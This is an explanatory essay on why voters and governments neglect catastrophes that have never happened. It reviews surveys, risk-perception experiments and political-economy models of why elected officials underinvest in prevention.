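# Why voters and governments neglect catastrophes that have never happened, and how to regulate without learning from experience

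## What the problem is and the terms it needs

Governments manage floods largely by experience. After a flood, engineers revise their estimates, and legislators change the rules on levees and on where people may build. The record of past floods is long enough to estimate the probability of future ones. Before New Orleans flooded in 2005, the US Army Corps of Engineers had estimated the yearly probability of such a flood at 0.33%, which is almost 10% over thirty years, as the American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner noted in *Public policy towards catastrophe* (2008).

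No engineered pandemic has ever ended civilization, so there is no record to learn from. There is some reason to think one could. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) cites Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus for pest mice and accidentally produced a mousepox virus that killed 100% of unvaccinated mice and 50% of vaccinated ones. That virus does not affect humans, and nobody can work out from it how likely a human equivalent is or which rules would prevent one. If the first human case were bad enough, there might be nobody left to write better rules.

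People who study catastrophes without precedent argue that democratic politics gives these dangers too little attention, because voters and officials respond to events they remember. They also argue that policy usually improves when people make mistakes and correct them, but that this method is not available when one mistake is a global catastrophe.

Either claim could be true without the other. In New Orleans the problem was attention, not learning. Officials knew the odds and prepared too little, but the country survived the flood and could change its defences afterwards. All-out nuclear war during the Cold War is closer to the reverse. Few dangers have had more attention from governments, and President Kennedy reportedly once put the chance of a US–Soviet nuclear war at between one in three and even, but nobody had experience of such a war to learn from. The remedies differ too. Better-informed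 voters might fix most of a lack of attention, but a government that could not learn from experience would still not know whether its precautions worked, even if it thought about nothing else.

### Catastrophe, extinction and precedent

A *global catastrophe* is an event that kills a large share of people worldwide or ruins their lives, though the field has no single precise definition, according to *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. This definition follows Bostrom, who sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity. An "endurable" disaster is one that victims can recover from or at least cope with, while a "terminal" one kills or permanently cripples them. Existential risks are both global and terminal. A world war fought with conventional weapons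 would be global but endurable, since humanity could eventually recover.

The claim that we cannot learn from experience is literally true only of extinction, which leaves nobody to draw the lessons. Survivors of an endurable catastrophe could learn from it, so there the claim is a judgement that the harm would be too terrible to accept for the sake of the lesson.

Definitions of these terms vary. Since 2022, the U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* title has defined existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. This leaves out the permanent loss of humanity's potential, which Bostrom's definition includes. The Code uses a much wider term, "global catastrophic risk", for events that would significantly harm or set back civilization at the global scale. Posner's book *Catastrophe* (2004) set a high threshold, and the law professor Jonathan Wiener noted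 in a 2005 review that even the 1918 influenza, which killed 20 to 40 million people, did not meet it. Yet Posner included that influenza in a list of catastrophic risks in *Coping with Catastrophic Risks*, which he wrote for Project Syndicate a year after the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004.

An *unprecedented risk* is a risk of a kind of event that has never happened. It is easy to confuse with a rare risk or a forgotten one. Asteroid impacts are rare. An object roughly 50 metres across exploded over Siberia in 1908 and flattened a 50-kilometre circle of forest, and *The Big One*, Parson's (2007) review of Posner's book, puts impacts of that size at one every few centuries. Craters on the Earth and Moon let astronomers estimate the odds of larger ones. The 1918 influenza is better described as forgotten, because almost nobody alive remembers it, although it is well documented. A pandemic that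 ends civilization is an unprecedented risk, because no pandemic has ever done so.

In the column, Posner groups all of these together, writing that it is wrong to ignore a disaster just because it "has not occurred recently or even within human memory (or even ever)". This seems like good advice, but the grouping is a risky guide to evidence because most of what researchers know about neglect comes from floods, earthquakes and epidemics, which are rare or forgotten rather than unprecedented. Those findings may not apply to unprecedented risks. People might neglect a danger even more when it has never had a victim, or they might neglect it less because its novelty frightens them.

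Whether a catastrophe counts as unprecedented also depends on how broadly one defines the type of event. Pandemics have happened many times, but no engineered pandemic has killed most people. Bostrom acknowledged that smaller asteroid impacts help to quantify the risk of a larger one, but held that most of the serious existential risks have no precedent.

### What "attention" can mean

Someone who complains that the public neglects a danger may mean that people do not believe it is real, that they believe it but do not worry, or that they worry but vote on other issues. The complaint may also be about legislatures, which can fail to pass laws whatever voters feel. Surveys bear very differently on each of these complaints.

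Disbelief looks like the weakest of them. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, by Coleman, Caviola, Lewis and colleagues, reports five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China, in which the median American put the chance of human extinction this century at 5%. That estimate is uncertain. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) cites an earlier American median of about 15% for extinction by 2100 from artificial intelligence alone, three times the figure for all causes together. But neither number is close to zero. The social psychologist Matthew Billet and colleagues found that one in three Americans regards the end of the world as personal and imminent, according to DW's *American apocalypse* (2026). Some of those people have in mind a religious prophecy, or a collapse followed by a utopia, so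 the figure doesn't measure how many expect extinction. Those who expect the end in their lifetimes tend to want costly action against global risks, while those who think the end is in God's hands tend not to.

Worry is harder to measure because, as YouGov found, naming a possible cause of extinction makes people more likely to say they are concerned. Rethink Priorities avoided this in a 2024 survey of about 1,500 British adults by asking them to list, without prompting, the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next hundred years. Climate change came up in 58% of answers, nuclear weapons in 42% and pandemics in 37%.

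An open question of that sort comes closer to measuring *salience*, which is how readily an issue comes to mind and how much it weighs in a decision such as a vote. Much of the argument about attention rests on a proposed link between salience and memory called the *availability heuristic*, in which people judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples. Concern about disease moved roughly as the heuristic predicts. HSToday reported that in a Pew Research Center survey in March 2020, 79% of Americans called outbreaks of infectious disease a major threat to the country, 27 percentage points more than during the Ebola outbreak of 2014. This is weak evidence for a bias, though, because a pandemic had arrived, and people who judged the risk accurately would have grown more worried too.

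The public looks much less engaged when asked about priorities. The Americans who put the chance of extinction at 5% also said it would have to be around 30% before preventing extinction became the highest priority. They wanted far more resources devoted to prevention, but saw it as one important issue among several. Friedman (2014) offers a reason why people can consider a risk serious without making it a top priority. In a survey of 3,000 Americans about 100 life-threatening risks, respondents' priorities mainly reflected their views on which victims deserve protection and where government ought to intervene, and misjudging the size of the danger mattered less. If that carries over to global catastrophes, correcting people's estimates would change few votes. It may not carry over, since Friedman's leading examples, such as terrorism and violent crime, already have many victims.

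Public support also does not reliably turn into policy. In *Majority public support for government action on catastrophic risks*, Kerr, Boyd and Wilson (2025) surveyed 1,012 New Zealanders and found that 66% favoured specific government plans for catastrophes such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, while 8 to 15% opposed such measures outright. The country still plans mainly for earthquakes, eruptions and severe space weather. People can agree with a proposal in a survey without giving anything up, and their agreement is weak evidence of which issues will decide their vote.

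Laws can also pass without visible public demand. The American definitions quoted above come from the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Congress passed in December 2022 as part of a defence authorization act. It requires an assessment of global catastrophic risk and a report to Congress within a year and every ten years after that, which is a modest form of attention. Officials, though, often describe a more reactive government. Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, interviewed 16 people who work on AI or biotechnology policy in and around the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission. Several said that disasters of some size have to happen before better systems get built. The interviewers found their subjects through personal contacts, so the study shows only what some insiders believe.

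People have considered the end of the world, so the claim about attention is most plausible as a claim about votes and laws.

### Where the two claims come from

Both appear in Bostrom's 2002 paper, which gives four reasons why ordinary risk management fails against existential risks. The best known is that our approach "cannot be one of trial-and-error". We can't see what happens, limit the damage and learn from it when the damage is final, so societies need foresight and a willingness to accept the moral burden and economic cost of acting first. Another reason is that our institutions, moral norms and habits of mind for dealing with risk developed in response to recurring hazards, such as dangerous animals, poisonous foods, car accidents and epidemics. People may find it hard to take existential risks seriously simply because they have never witnessed an existential disaster.

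The other two reasons have less to do with experience, since both would apply even to a danger that struck every decade. Reducing an existential risk is a global public good, which means everyone benefits whether or not they pay for it, so markets will probably supply too little of it and countries may have to act together. If the welfare of future generations counts, the harm is also larger, by a factor that depends on how much we discount the future.

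Bostrom was more confident that trial and error cannot manage existential risks than that people's fear is badly calibrated to them. Trial and error fails almost by definition if the error is extinction. The claim about fear is a psychological hypothesis. Bostrom called the data on biases in risk estimation ambiguous and warned that even firm findings about personal risks would apply to existential ones only with care. He also complained that scholars had written more about the dung fly than about existential risk. Both claims bear on pre-emptive action. Bostrom argued that, without some public support, democracies will struggle to act decisively before a visible demonstration of what is at stake, and that the demonstration might itself be the existential disaster.

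Posner's *Catastrophe* brought the subject to lawyers and economists two years later. It concentrates on four dangers: asteroid impact, abrupt climate change, bioterrorism and a particle-accelerator accident in which a "strangelet", an exotic form of matter, converts the whole planet into matter like itself. Posner argued that all of them deserve more effort than they get, and blamed the shortfall partly on psychology and partly on politics. The later column mentions politicians' short terms, officials' limited attention, and each country's hope that a richer one will pay.

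Posner's remedy was cost-benefit analysis, in places run backwards. Divide what a society spends each year on avoiding a disaster by the loss the disaster would cause, and the result is the yearly probability at which that spending would roughly make sense:

implied probability = annual spending ÷ loss

The United States was spending about $4 million a year on the asteroid threat. A two-kilometre asteroid might kill 1.5 billion people, a loss of $3 quadrillion if each life is valued at $2 million. That spending would match the expected annual loss only if the chance of such an impact were about 1 in 800 million a year. Astronomers' estimate was nearer 1 in 250,000, so spending looked too low by a factor of thousands.

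Parson accepts the conclusion about asteroids but doubts the method. The formula ignores how much a further dollar would reduce the risk, and if no available measure would reduce it, the right amount to spend is nothing. The method also works worst where it is most needed. For the accelerator accident, physicists' upper bounds on the yearly probability ran from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 500 billion, and small, defensible changes to the inputs reverse the answer. In *Thinking about the indeterminate* (2005), Baruch Fischhoff, a researcher on judgement and risk, made a related objection, asking how anyone can know that society is doing too little about these risks if nobody knows how big they are. This is a fair objection to the general claim about attention, because calling a response "too little" requires a standard, and for unprecedented risks that standard is itself a guess.

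In his review of Posner, Wiener named the problem the "tragedy of the uncommons". In the tragedy of the commons, people who share a forest or a fishery overuse it, but scarcity builds up gradually, prices rise, and communities often learn to restrain themselves. A rare annihilating event may give no such warning. Wiener developed the idea in a 2016 article and in a public lecture, which the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk summarised in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*. In the lecture, he gives three causes of neglect. The first is *unavailability*, the availability heuristic in reverse, in which people treat a danger as remote because they have no example to recall. The second is *mass numbing*, in which concern doesn't keep pace with the number of potential victims. The third is *underdeterrence*, in which people have too little incentive to take care because no later penalty could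 match the harm.

Wiener also argued that the inability to learn from experience is the best reason for precaution in advance, and a stronger one than uncertainty. Almost every new product is uncertain in some respect, but for most of them a society can wait, watch and correct, so his argument supports precaution in fewer cases. It also doesn't justify every precaution, because some create catastrophic risks of their own. The 2005 review gives the example of an attempt to deflect an asteroid, which might break it into pieces that are more likely to hit the Earth.

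The lecture's most testable observation is that the public tends to be more alarmed than experts by familiar, vivid risks but less alarmed by what Wiener calls uncommons risks. Bostrom's figures fit this pattern. His 2002 paper calls any estimate below 25% for the probability of existential disaster misguided, while the American public's estimate for extinction this century is 5%. But this is weak evidence, because Bostrom is only one philosopher, and his figure has no time limit and covers more than extinction. Parson, however, notes that people tend to ignore very small probabilities unless the danger is unknown, uncontrollable or dreaded, in which case they tend to overestimate them. An engineered pandemic is arguably all three, so on that evidence the public should fear it more than experts do. If the public does not, unavailability and numbing must be strong enough to outweigh dread.

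## Experiments on how people judge rare and very large dangers

Experiments are better than surveys at separating the dread that an engineered pandemic inspires from the complacency of never having seen one, because experimenters can change one feature of a danger and leave the rest alone. They have varied how easily examples come to mind, how people learn the odds, how frightening the outcome is and how many people it kills. Very few of these experiments concern a danger that has never happened, so it is unclear whether most of the results apply to such dangers.

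### What comes to mind

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, introduced the availability heuristic with experiments that did not involve danger. In one, 152 people judged whether the letters K, L, N, R and V appear more often as the first letter of an English word or as the third. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of the letters, and the median guess was that first place is twice as common. People made this mistake because words that begin with K, for example, are easier to think of than words with K in third place. In a similar experiment, paying people for accurate answers made no difference.

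The heuristic often works well, since common things are usually easier to recall. People are also good at sensing how much they could recall. In another experiment, participants took seven seconds to guess how many items in a category, such as flowers or Russian novelists, they could list in two minutes. Across 16 categories, the average guess correlated at 0.93 with the average number people listed.

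People also judge how common something is by how easily they can construct an example, not just by how easily they remember one. Tversky and Kahneman asked 118 Israeli high-school students how many different committees of a given size ten people could form. Small committees are easier to picture, and the students' guesses fell as the committees grew. In fact, there are as many committees of two as of eight, because every choice of two members leaves out a different eight.

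This matters for unprecedented risks because many people can imagine them even though nobody can remember one. The British adults in the Rethink Priorities survey readily named nuclear weapons and climate change as likely causes of human extinction, so a danger can come to mind easily even without past examples. The heuristic gives more reason to expect neglect when a danger is hard to picture as well as new.

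Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, applied the theory to causes of death. They showed 106 pairs of causes to 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters in Eugene, Oregon, and asked which cause in each pair killed more Americans and by what factor. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, yet only 20% of the students and 23% of the league members chose strokes. Most students thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, although asthma killed about 20 times as many.

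Another 74 students estimated the yearly deaths from each cause directly. To give them a sense of scale, the researchers told some that car accidents killed 50,000 people a year and the others that electrocution killed 1,000. Both groups overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. Botulism killed about two Americans a year, but the average estimate was 379 in the first group and 88 in the second. Both groups also gave higher estimates for floods and tornadoes than for less dramatic causes of similar frequency.

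Smallpox was the closest thing on the list to a danger without victims, since it had killed nobody in the United States since 1949. The students' average estimates were still 88 deaths a year in one group and 37 in the other, so the lack of recent deaths did not lead them to judge it harmless. But smallpox has a long and famous history, so it is at most a forgotten risk rather than an unprecedented one. The researchers also left obscure causes off the list, and a list reminds people of dangers that voters might never think of unprompted.

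The estimates also depended heavily on the starting figure. Students who started from 50,000 car deaths gave higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes. This is a reason to be cautious about any survey that asks people to estimate the chance of extinction.

Lichtenstein and her colleagues suspected that newspapers were part of the explanation. Over 184 days, the local paper reported homicides 9.6 times as often as suicides, although homicides were 23% less frequent. It reported no deaths from diabetes, which killed about 39,000 Americans a year. The causes it covered most were also the ones that students tended to overestimate. Whether coverage shapes judgement is still disputed. *The perception of dramatic risks: Biased media, but unbiased minds* (Pachur, 2024) re-examines the study and, as its subtitle indicates, accepts that the media are biased but not that people's minds are.

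The researchers told 30 students that people overestimate memorable and well-publicized causes of death, and asked them to correct for this. Across 31 pairs of causes, they did no better than 22 students who had not been warned. Voters who learn about the availability heuristic may be no less subject to it.

### Learning the odds from a description or from experience

The Oregon students had to supply the numbers themselves, but when experimenters supply the odds, the bias depends on how they do it. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes decisions from description, as when a patient reads a pill leaflet, from decisions from experience, as when someone crosses a busy street with only past crossings to go on. People who read the odds tend to choose as if rare outcomes were more likely than they are, while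 people who learn by sampling outcomes tend to choose as if rare outcomes were less likely than they are. Psychologists call this difference the *description-experience gap*.

A year earlier, Greg Barron and Ido Erev had found that people who learned the odds from experience acted as if rare outcomes hardly mattered. In one of their games, people chose repeatedly between losing 3 points for certain and a gamble that lost 32 points one time in ten and otherwise lost nothing. The gamble lost slightly more on average, 3.2 points, but people took it 60% of the time. In a mirror-image game with gains, people chose a 10% chance of winning 32 points over a certain 3 only 28% of the time.

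Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, describe systematic differences, across a dozen years of research, between choices people make after reading the odds and choices they make from experience. The gap can be small. In one later replication, the difference was in the expected direction, but only 48% of choices from description fitted the overweighting of rare events, against 43% of choices from experience.

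Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year. The probability that sixty years pass without one is

0.99^60 ≈ 0.55

so about 55% of people who live with this risk for sixty years never see the disaster. Someone who sees it once in that time and goes by personal experience will put the yearly chance at 1 in 60, which is too high. These errors cancel out on average, but most people have seen nothing and will underestimate the danger. If the yearly chance is 1 in 1,000, about 94% see nothing in sixty years.

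Psychologists disagree about whether small samples fully explain the description-experience gap. Craig Fox and Liat Hadar proposed in 2006 that they do, but Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that there is more to it. Glöckner, Hilbig and colleagues, in *The reversed description-experience gap*, reanalysed two earlier data sets and ran three new experiments, and found that the gap reverses after controlling for unrepresentative samples. If small samples are the only problem, longer records should fix it, but people who underweight rare events they have already seen would need some other help. The dispute matters less for unprecedented risks, because a longer record is no use for an event that has never happened.

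Local disasters also differ from global ones in who has experienced them. If towns flood independently, each with a 1% annual risk, about 45% of them will have flooded at least once after sixty years, and their residents can warn the others. Everyone shares the same experience of a global catastrophe, so if it has not happened, there are no survivors anywhere to disagree with the majority.

People can only learn about an unprecedented danger from a description. On the simplest reading of the description-experience gap, they should therefore give it too much weight, which counts against the claim that voters neglect such dangers. But voters may still neglect them because they treat years without a catastrophe as experience, even when they have been told the odds.

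Another repeated game provides some direct evidence for this reply. People are told that they can either lose 1 point for certain or take a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20. At first they tend to prefer the certain loss, but once they start to see results, they switch to the gamble in fewer than five rounds. The chance of getting through four rounds of the gamble without a loss is about 81%, so most people will have seen nothing bad happen by then. They already knew the odds, so they learned nothing about the risk from those rounds. Both options lose the same number of points on average, so neither is a mistake, but the switch suggests that a warning may lose its force after a short uneventful period.

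Extrapolating from a few rounds of a points game to decades without a nuclear war is a big step, but the pattern resembles how householders drop their flood insurance after some dry years. If it also holds for global catastrophes, a new danger might get the most attention when experts first describe it, and less with each year that nothing happens.

The descriptions that voters get may also be less effective than the ones in experiments. Elke Weber, who co-wrote the 2004 paper, argued in 2006 that global warming alarmed people so little because most of them knew it from statistics, which rarely frighten anyone as much as personal experience does. In a laboratory, participants see the odds next to the payoffs and have to choose. People who come across a scientific report on the climate have many other things to attend to. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig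 and Wulff, 2021) treats description and experience as two imperfect ways of learning about dangers that range from drug use to pandemics and climate change. Weber's argument implies that concern about the climate should grow as more people live through heatwaves and floods, but people cannot gain comparable experience of extinction.

### Dread and near misses

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Zeckhauser worry that individuals and governments make the opposite mistake and overreact. They argue that this happens because, when a danger is frightening enough, people respond to how bad the outcome would be and barely notice how unlikely it is. They call this *probability neglect*.

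In the best-known experiment, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid a painful electric shock. The median answer was $7 for a 1% chance of the shock and only $10 for a 99% chance. When the threat was losing $20, the medians were $1 and $18. The probability affected what people would pay much less when they faced pain than when they faced losing money.

Probability neglect is compatible with the neglect of global catastrophes. Someone who ignores probability will overreact to a remote danger that is easy to picture, but will also fail to react when the chance of a dreadful event rises from one in a million to one in a thousand. Their level of concern depends mostly on how vivid the danger is. An electric shock is easy to imagine, and so is terrorism, one of Sunstein and Zeckhauser's main concerns. It's much less clear that the phrase "human extinction"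 frightens anyone in the same way. An engineered pandemic probably falls somewhere in between, since most adults remember COVID-19, but none of these experiments tested reactions to one.

People often draw the wrong lesson from near misses, which are events that could have been disasters but were not. This makes near misses a less useful substitute for experience of a disaster that has never happened. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue that organizations learn from obvious failures but not from near misses, because managers count a near miss as a success and feel safer afterwards. In one of their experiments, everyone saw data on past failures, and one group also read about near misses. That group was more willing to take the risk, although luck had played a part in the good outcomes.

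Later experiments suggest that the effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) used scenarios such as a hurricane threatening a house and a storm approaching an oil rig. People became complacent when they saw the near miss as a disaster that did not occur, but took more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened.

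The same near miss can often support two interpretations. After a false alarm of nuclear attack, one official might conclude that the safeguards worked, and another that the world was one bad decision away from war. The facts may not settle which of them is right, because nobody knows how likely the disaster was. Some industries run near-miss reporting systems, which depend on staff who see these events as signs of danger often enough to report them.

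### The size of the loss

Wiener's idea of mass numbing owes much to Paul Slovic, who co-wrote the causes-of-death study and calls the effect *psychic numbing*. Some of the main experimental support for the idea comes from a 1997 paper by Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and others, which reported that people would rather save 4,500 lives out of 11,000 than 4,500 out of 250,000.

This result has not held up well. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, tried to replicate two of the original studies. FORRT's *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, an entry in its replication database, records the overall outcome as mixed. Three attempts to replicate the first study found the opposite effect, with people more sensitive to lives in the larger group.

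Even if the original effect were reliable, it might not explain indifference to extinction. People who care about the *proportion* of lives saved should care a great deal about a danger that threatens 100% of them. This kind of numbing better explains indifference to a distant famine than to the end of the human species. Psychologists also disagree about what causes the numbing. Some think the capacity for compassion runs out, while others think people suppress their feelings when there are many victims.

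Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, studied how people judge human extinction, using a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dead or the one between 80% and 100% dead. The researchers counted people as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they chose the second difference.

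Most participants did not think the step from losing 80% of humanity to losing everyone was worse than the step from no catastrophe to losing 80%. The step to 80% kills four times as many people, so someone who only counts deaths will find it worse. Someone who cares about all the generations that might follow will find the step to extinction worse, because humanity could recover from the loss of 80% but not from the loss of everyone. The researchers tested 1,251 British and 855 American adults, and gave different groups different versions of the experiment.

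| Version of the question | British adults who found extinction uniquely bad | American adults who found extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|---|
| 80% or 100% of people die | 23% | 19% |
| 80% or 100% of zebras die | 44% | 35% |
| 80% or 100% of people become sterile | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| People die, but if anyone survives, humanity eventually has a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% |

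Schubert and colleagues designed the zebra and sterility versions to draw attention away from immediate human suffering. In these versions, more people found extinction uniquely bad, although the American result for sterility fell just short of statistical significance. They conclude that people normally focus on the victims and overlook the lost future.

The reminder had a large effect, but the effect is hard to interpret. Participants were told to remember the long-term consequences and that extinction leaves humanity with no future, so some may have guessed which answer the researchers had in mind. The happy future, unlike the reminder, changes the facts of the case. Someone who expects the future to be mediocre can reasonably give one answer in the first version and another in the last.

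The researchers also tested two smaller groups. Among 196 Oxford students, 37% of those who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad in the basic version, and 77% did in the version with the happy future. Among 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause, the figures were 86% and 95%. People who care most about the problem evidently don't need to be told of a happy future to judge extinction uniquely bad. The experiment does not show whether this view drew them to the cause or resulted from it.

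These findings show that the public's reasons for preventing extinction are mostly reasons for preventing any enormous catastrophe. A government that acted on those reasons would spend a lot to prevent both, and would not give extinction the special status that Bostrom gives it. The findings don't show that the public is mistaken, because whether the loss of future generations is a harm on top of the deaths is a moral question on which philosophers disagree.

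What people expect after a catastrophe also affects how they respond outside experiments. Billet, who surveyed Americans about the end of the world, told DW that people who believe they have a personal role in the apocalypse, and expect a utopia afterwards, can tolerate threats that distress others. Expecting a utopia seems to have the opposite effect here from the one in Schubert's experiment, where it made extinction seem worse because people had to survive to reach it.

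### From estimates to priorities

If people neglect extinction because they misjudge its probability or scale, correcting the misjudgement should change their priorities. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, published in February 2026, reports two failed attempts to do this.

The first experiment, with 1,000 Americans, tried to make the scale of extinction more obvious. Half the participants first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million, and said how likely it would have to be before reducing it became society's highest priority. All of them then answered the same question about a risk to the whole world. Answering the city question first lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%. But the two groups divided resources between extinction risks and issues such as healthcare and homelessness in nearly the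 same way.

In the second attempt, some of 568 Americans took a 10- to 15-minute course on expected value, which means multiplying the probability of an outcome by how good or bad it would be. Priorities again stayed the same. But the course unintentionally lowered estimates of the chance of extinction this century, to a median of 5%, compared with 12% among people who did not take it. Perhaps practice with probabilities made them more careful with large numbers.

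Priorities also depended on the form of the question. In one of the surveys, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the "very highest priority" of governments and society. In another, Americans ranked eight issues, and extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, but ahead of transportation and car crashes. The ranking is probably the better guide to politics, because it makes people choose between issues.

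People disagree so widely about the risk of extinction that a single median is a poor summary of their estimates. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, a survey of 395 people, also found a median estimate of 5% for extinction within a hundred years. But the most common answer was zero, given by a fifth of respondents, while 13% put the chance at 50% or more. Over five hundred years the median rose to 20%, close to the 23% implied by a constant 5% per century, so the typical answers were more coherent than one might expect.

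People who do take these risks seriously still have to decide which to work on. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, asked participants to split an imaginary $100 million among projects against three independent risks, so as to minimize the chance that any of the disasters would happen. The probability of surviving all three is a product:

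P(survival) = (s₁ + a₁v₁) × (s₂ + a₂v₂) × (s₃ + a₃v₃)

Here s is the probability of surviving a risk with no new spending, v is the money spent on it, and a is how much each dollar helps. Because the terms multiply, the gain in the overall chance of survival depends on the *proportional* improvement in each. Suppose humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one risk and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% to 9% gives an overall chance of 3.6%, while raising the 40% to 80% gives only 3.2%, although the second increase is much larger in percentage points. The best strategy is to spend first on the risk with the lowest ratio of s to a, until that ratio rises to match the next lowest.

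The 783 Americans who completed the first experiment spread the money too evenly. They rightly gave more to risks that were cheap to reduce, but gave too little extra to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. The pattern persisted under other versions of the instructions, including some that emphasized the chance of survival. People seem to have trouble estimating the result of a multiplication in general. When Tversky and Kahneman gave people five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, the median answer was 2,250, but the correct answer is 40,320.

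This result may matter less for real policy than the paper's title suggests. The experimenters drew survival probabilities from between 1% and 99%. If the chance of surviving each real risk this century is above 90%, the best split depends almost entirely on how much a dollar helps against each risk, which participants handled better. Splitting the money too evenly could still be wasteful. But the model assumes that the last dollar spent on a risk helps as much as the first, and if returns diminish, spreading the money is more sensible than it looks here.

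### What choices in a laboratory can show about voters

Experiments of this kind are better at identifying what changes people's judgements than at measuring how strong the effect is among voters. Random assignment gives good evidence that a reminder about the long term changed answers about extinction, but no evidence that anyone would remember the reminder a month later, let alone at an election. In a blog post about the experiments, Schubert (2019) cautioned that lay views on extinction may be relatively unstable.

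The 2026 paper contains a sign of this instability. In both of its experiments, Americans weighed extinction against current issues on a scale from −3 to +3, where positive numbers give extinction more weight. The control group averaged +0.54 in the experiment with the city question and −0.68 in the experiment with the course. This difference between two groups that received neither intervention is far larger than the effect of either one. The order and wording of the questions differed between the experiments, which may explain the whole difference.

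The evidence is also thin. The Oregon Research Institute's *The End of the World*, a project that began in May 2025, says there is little research on public views of extinction. Most participants in the extinction studies came from paid online panels. Much of the older research on rare events used students who played for small stakes or none.

Experimental choices are simpler than political ones too. *The future of decisions from experience* (2023) describes the standard task, in which people repeatedly choose between two options, learn from numerical feedback, and can change their choice in the next round. A voter chooses every few years among candidates who differ on dozens of issues, and one ballot almost never decides the result. If a precaution works, the voter sees no disaster, but would probably have seen none without it either. Even a voter who judged the risk perfectly would struggle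 to tell which politicians deserved credit.

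## Models of why elected officials underinvest in prevention

Political scientists and economists have built models in which officials spend too little on prevention even though voters know the odds, want protection and vote sensibly. If these models are right, teaching people about a risk will not be enough, and officials and firms will also need different incentives.

Other models do assume that voters are biased. In one by Galanis et al. (2026), a disaster raises voters' estimates of future losses by more than a rational forecast would. This increases demand for protection, but rebuilding uses up the money and attention needed for it. In this model, voters who forecast correctly would pay attention to the risk without a disaster. In the models below, officials underinvest even when voters forecast correctly.

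### What voters can learn from a quiet term

Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of striking in any four-year term. A careful incumbent pays for precautions that cut the chance to 0.1%, and another does nothing. If no disaster strikes, their safety records are identical, but the careful incumbent has spent more money.

A voter who starts out thinking that an incumbent is equally likely to be careful or careless can update with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence:

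P(careful, given a quiet term) = 0.999 ÷ (0.999 + 0.990) ≈ 50.2%

At that rate, the voter would need 243 quiet terms in a row, or almost a thousand years, to become 90% sure that the precautions were in place. But a single disaster that voters survive would be enough to raise the probability that the incumbent was careless from 50% to 91%.

*Learning about Voter Rationality* (Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg, 2018) uses a similar idea to explain why incumbents often lose votes after natural disasters. In its example, voters think the incumbent is probably better than the challenger. Without a hurricane, they learn nothing about preparedness and re-elect the incumbent. After a hurricane, they can see whether the incumbent prepared well, and they replace one who did not. If 70% of incumbents prepared well, all incumbents win where there was no hurricane and 70% win where there was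 one.

Incumbents would lose votes after storms even if voters were rational, although many researchers had read such losses as a sign that voters irrationally blame politicians for the weather. A storm can also help a good incumbent when voters start out preferring the challenger, because it gives the incumbent a chance to win them over by showing how well they prepared. The natural remedy is to test preparedness without waiting for a storm, for example with independent inspections whose results officials have to publish before an election.

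### Work that only matters in a crisis

*Hoping for the best, unprepared for the worst* (Fox and Van Weelden, 2015) models an official who wants to stay in office. Voters can't see the official's ability or actions, so they judge ability by outcomes alone. If the possible crisis is catastrophic, voters are better off when the official works to prevent it. But if the crisis is rare enough, the official works instead on things that benefit voters when no crisis comes.

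Some invented numbers show why. Suppose an official has time either to prepare for a crisis or to improve schools, and has these chances of re-election:

| The official works on | If the term is quiet | If a crisis strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | 50% | 90% |
| Schools | 60% | 10% |

In a term without a crisis, an official who worked on prevention has worse schools to show and looks slightly less able. If the chance of a crisis is 1% per term, an official has a 50.4% chance of re-election after working on prevention and a 59.5% chance after working on schools. Prevention is the better choice for the official only when the chance of a crisis is above one in nine (about 11%).

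That threshold doesn't depend on how many people the crisis would kill, because the official can lose no more than the office. With enough lives at stake, voters might want prevention even if the odds of a crisis were one in a million, but the official would still choose schools. If anything, these numbers overstate the official's incentive to choose prevention, since they assume that voters heavily reward officials who prepared for a crisis that came.

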